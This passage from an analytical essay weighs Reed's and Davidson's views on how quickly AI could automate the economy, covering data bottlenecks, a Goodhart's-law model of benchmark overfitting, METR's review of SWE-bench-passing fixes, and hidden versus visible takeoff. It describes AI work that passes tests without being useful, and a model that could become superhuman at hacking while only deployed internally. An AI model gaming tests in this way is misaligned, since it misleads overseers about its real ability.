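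A better learner would need fewer of those rounds, but some of the delay would remain. A company may need to watch millions of kilometres of driving to show that serious crashes are rare, however quickly the car learned to drive.

### Customers inside a simulation

Reed argues that developers can't avoid the need for real-world data by simulating the world, because a model can't simulate a job accurately until it understands the job, and it needs the missing data to understand it.

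Reed also has a more fundamental objection, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people want becomes known when they choose, such as by buying one product over another. Before they choose, there is no record to collect, and Reed suspects that no simulator could produce one, however intelligent. He compares the isolated superintelligence to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy, and the other players make it worthless within minutes.

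Hayek's is a good argument that a model needs some contact with the market, but a little contact can teach it a lot. A company that offers a product to 1,000 randomly chosen customers learns the share who would buy it to within about three percentage points. An online shop can do that in a day and try again the next. The need for contact slows learning most where people rarely make the choice, as in a presidential election, which gives a campaign one result every four years however fast the model runs.

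Tastes and tasks also change. Reed credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with the idea that the work worth automating will shift as AI spreads through the economy, so releasing a model could make the data collected beforehand out of date.

### When a test becomes the target

Without real feedback, automated researchers would have to judge their progress by tests. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A school that targets exam results, for example, may drill its pupils on past papers, and their results then rise faster than their knowledge. Reed's "Goodhart singularity" is a much faster version of this failure, in which test scores appear to approach superintelligence but the abilities don't carry over outside the laboratory.

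A simple model gives a sense of the effect. Suppose automated researchers try 1,000 changes to a model and keep the one with the highest test score. Each change alters real ability by q and also alters the score by an error e that has nothing to do with ability. Both are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The best of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the expected real gain is

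3.24 × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If both standard deviations are 1, the best score is 4.6 points above average, of which 2.3 points are real. If the test is worse and σ_e is 3, the best score rises to 10.2 points above average, but the real part falls to 1.0 point.

Real ability still rises in both cases, so a poor test slows progress and hides the slowdown, but progress continues. The result can be worse if the tricks that raise a score also damage real ability. Davidson's plan to test on unfamiliar tasks helps, because a new test with different errors would reveal most of the false gain. It would not reveal an error that all the digital tests share, such as simulated customers who are always more patient than real ones.

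### Code that passes its tests

Reed's main evidence comes from programming. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests models' fixes for 500 real software problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68%. After allowing for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed. The rejected fixes had poor style, broke other code or did not solve the problem.

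This is solid evidence that a test score can overstate useful work, but Reed overstates what it shows. He calls the graders AI, but they were ordinary software tests. He also writes that developers can push up the scores without raising acceptance rates, but acceptance did rise from older models to newer ones. It rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, and METR considers even that difference weak evidence. The models had one attempt each and, unlike human programmers, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable code.

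Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test for one particular fix, so the test may reject other fixes that work.

People can build better graders. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of 150 tasks designed with more than 20 maintainers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of requirements, including the project's conventions. Each task took 40 hours, for a total of about 6,000 hours, or three years of one person's work. Reed could point out that the standard had to come from outside the AI company, and Davidson could answer that three years of work is very little.

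### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Davidson thinks companies could collect data on most jobs quickly. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4/12 = 333

years of experience. At 40 hours a week it comes to nearly 700,000 hours, which would cost about $35 million at $50 an hour. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and about $35 billion. AI companies already spend tens of billions of dollars on computing, so money would not rule it out.

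Whether 333 years is enough depends on sample efficiency. The table assumes a job that takes a person three years to learn.

| Experience a model needs, compared with a person | Total | Time for 1,000 people to record it |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 3 years | 1 day |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | under 4 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 3,000 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times as much | 30,000 years | 30 years |

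Davidson's estimate therefore holds even if AI remains a hundred times less efficient than people. If the gap were as large as the one Patel sees in driving, AI would take between 3 and 30 years to learn each job, unless far more people took part. For jobs that fewer than 1,000 people do, Davidson expects AI to shadow the one person who does the work, as an apprentice would, and to learn more slowly.

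The recordings would also all cover the same four months, however many cameras were used. They would include plenty of routine work and many rare events, but no complete example of a five-year building project, and nobody would yet know which of the recorded decisions had turned out well.

Reed told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt to use them would fail, and learning to use such data would take even longer. He thinks these delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Davidson assumes that the AI would by then cope with messy data as people do, which would remove much but not all of the delay.

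### Companies that keep their data

Many companies might refuse to take part. Their records and working methods set them apart from their competitors, who could end up using an AI trained on that information. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

Davidson gives two reasons why this might change. An AI company could pay a firm more than the firm ever expects to earn, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than inside one business. Or the firm could keep exclusive use of the model trained on its data. He finds the second reason more convincing, although AI would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. Clark reports that a start-up called Noeri has raised $110 million to do something similar, building separate models on different organisations' private data.

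Bargaining could fail even when everyone stands to gain. In a footnote to the Forethought analysis, Davidson imagines a sandwich industry with three companies, which make bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company now controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4. An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, so any one of them would do better by holding out while the other two sell. Those two would then share $1, less than the $2 they made before.

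Davidson expects competition to end most such deadlocks, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals come under strong pressure to do the same. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. Hospitals, public services and regulated monopolies face less competitive pressure. Reed, by contrast, thinks owners of data have far more bargaining power than they realise. He cites Ukraine, which already uses its wartime data to bargain.

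### The supply of experts

AI companies currently buy training material one skill at a time. Patel estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He found job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies, told the publication Transformer that the main limit is expertise. For example, his company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, but few people are really good at devising such attacks. Recordings of experts at work are mostly too unstructured for current training methods, and building environments too quickly produces "slop".

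In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) takes this spending as a sign of what the companies really expect. He argues that if they were close to a model that could learn on the job, they would not need to teach it Excel in advance. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task in each laboratory.

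Companies may also be spending this money to sell a useful product this year, whether or not a better learner arrives in three years. Patel grants that waste matters little for common tasks, because a company trains the model once and then uses it in billions of sessions.

He finds it implausible that AI researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it. But people can build things with abilities they lack themselves, such as aircraft. In an exchange with Clark on Import AI, Bradley expects current methods to automate much of a junior researcher's work but not the taste and creativity needed to choose a direction. He sees some promise in models' breadth, which might lead them to new designs through neuroscience, but less in automating the production of better data, which still depends on taste. Clark agreed that there is little evidence yet of AI having paradigm-shifting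 insights. If Bradley is right, the automated research meant to end the shortage of experts would stall, and the shortage would persist.

### A hidden takeoff or a visible one

In Davidson's account, outsiders might notice little of the decisive stage, because AI would become far better at AI research while improving much more slowly in unrelated occupations. AI would then spread through competitive industries within about a year, so governments that waited for signs in the wider economy would have very little time left to respond.

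Reed expects a slower process that people could watch. AI companies would have to win customers, negotiate for data and learn from failures industry by industry, or buy and run businesses themselves. Patel has described a similar future as a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI learn in many jobs at once and share what they learn. He doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work but the millionth would learn very little. In December 2025 he thought it might be another five to ten years before AI could learn on the job as well as humans do.

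Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how AI companies use their models internally. That follows only if a system must be good at everything before it is dangerous. He makes an exception for coding, where an AI company is its own customer and gets real feedback every day. A model that couldn't run a restaurant could therefore still become superhuman at breaking into computer systems without being released.

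Researchers could test the two views before a takeoff is complete. They could give each new model a job that appears in no training data and measure how many hours of practice it needs to reach a professional standard. If the hours fell tenfold with each generation, Davidson's four months of recording would soon be enough. If they barely fell while benchmark scores rose sharply, that would support Reed's view. Researchers could also develop several learning methods on digital tasks, rank them, and check whether the ranking held for physical and social work.

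AI companies' accounts would also be informative. If models are learning to learn, each new skill should require less spending on experts than the last, although total spending might still grow as companies add more skills. If deployment is the main source of ability, a company with many customers in one industry should pull ahead of equally capable rivals only in that industry.
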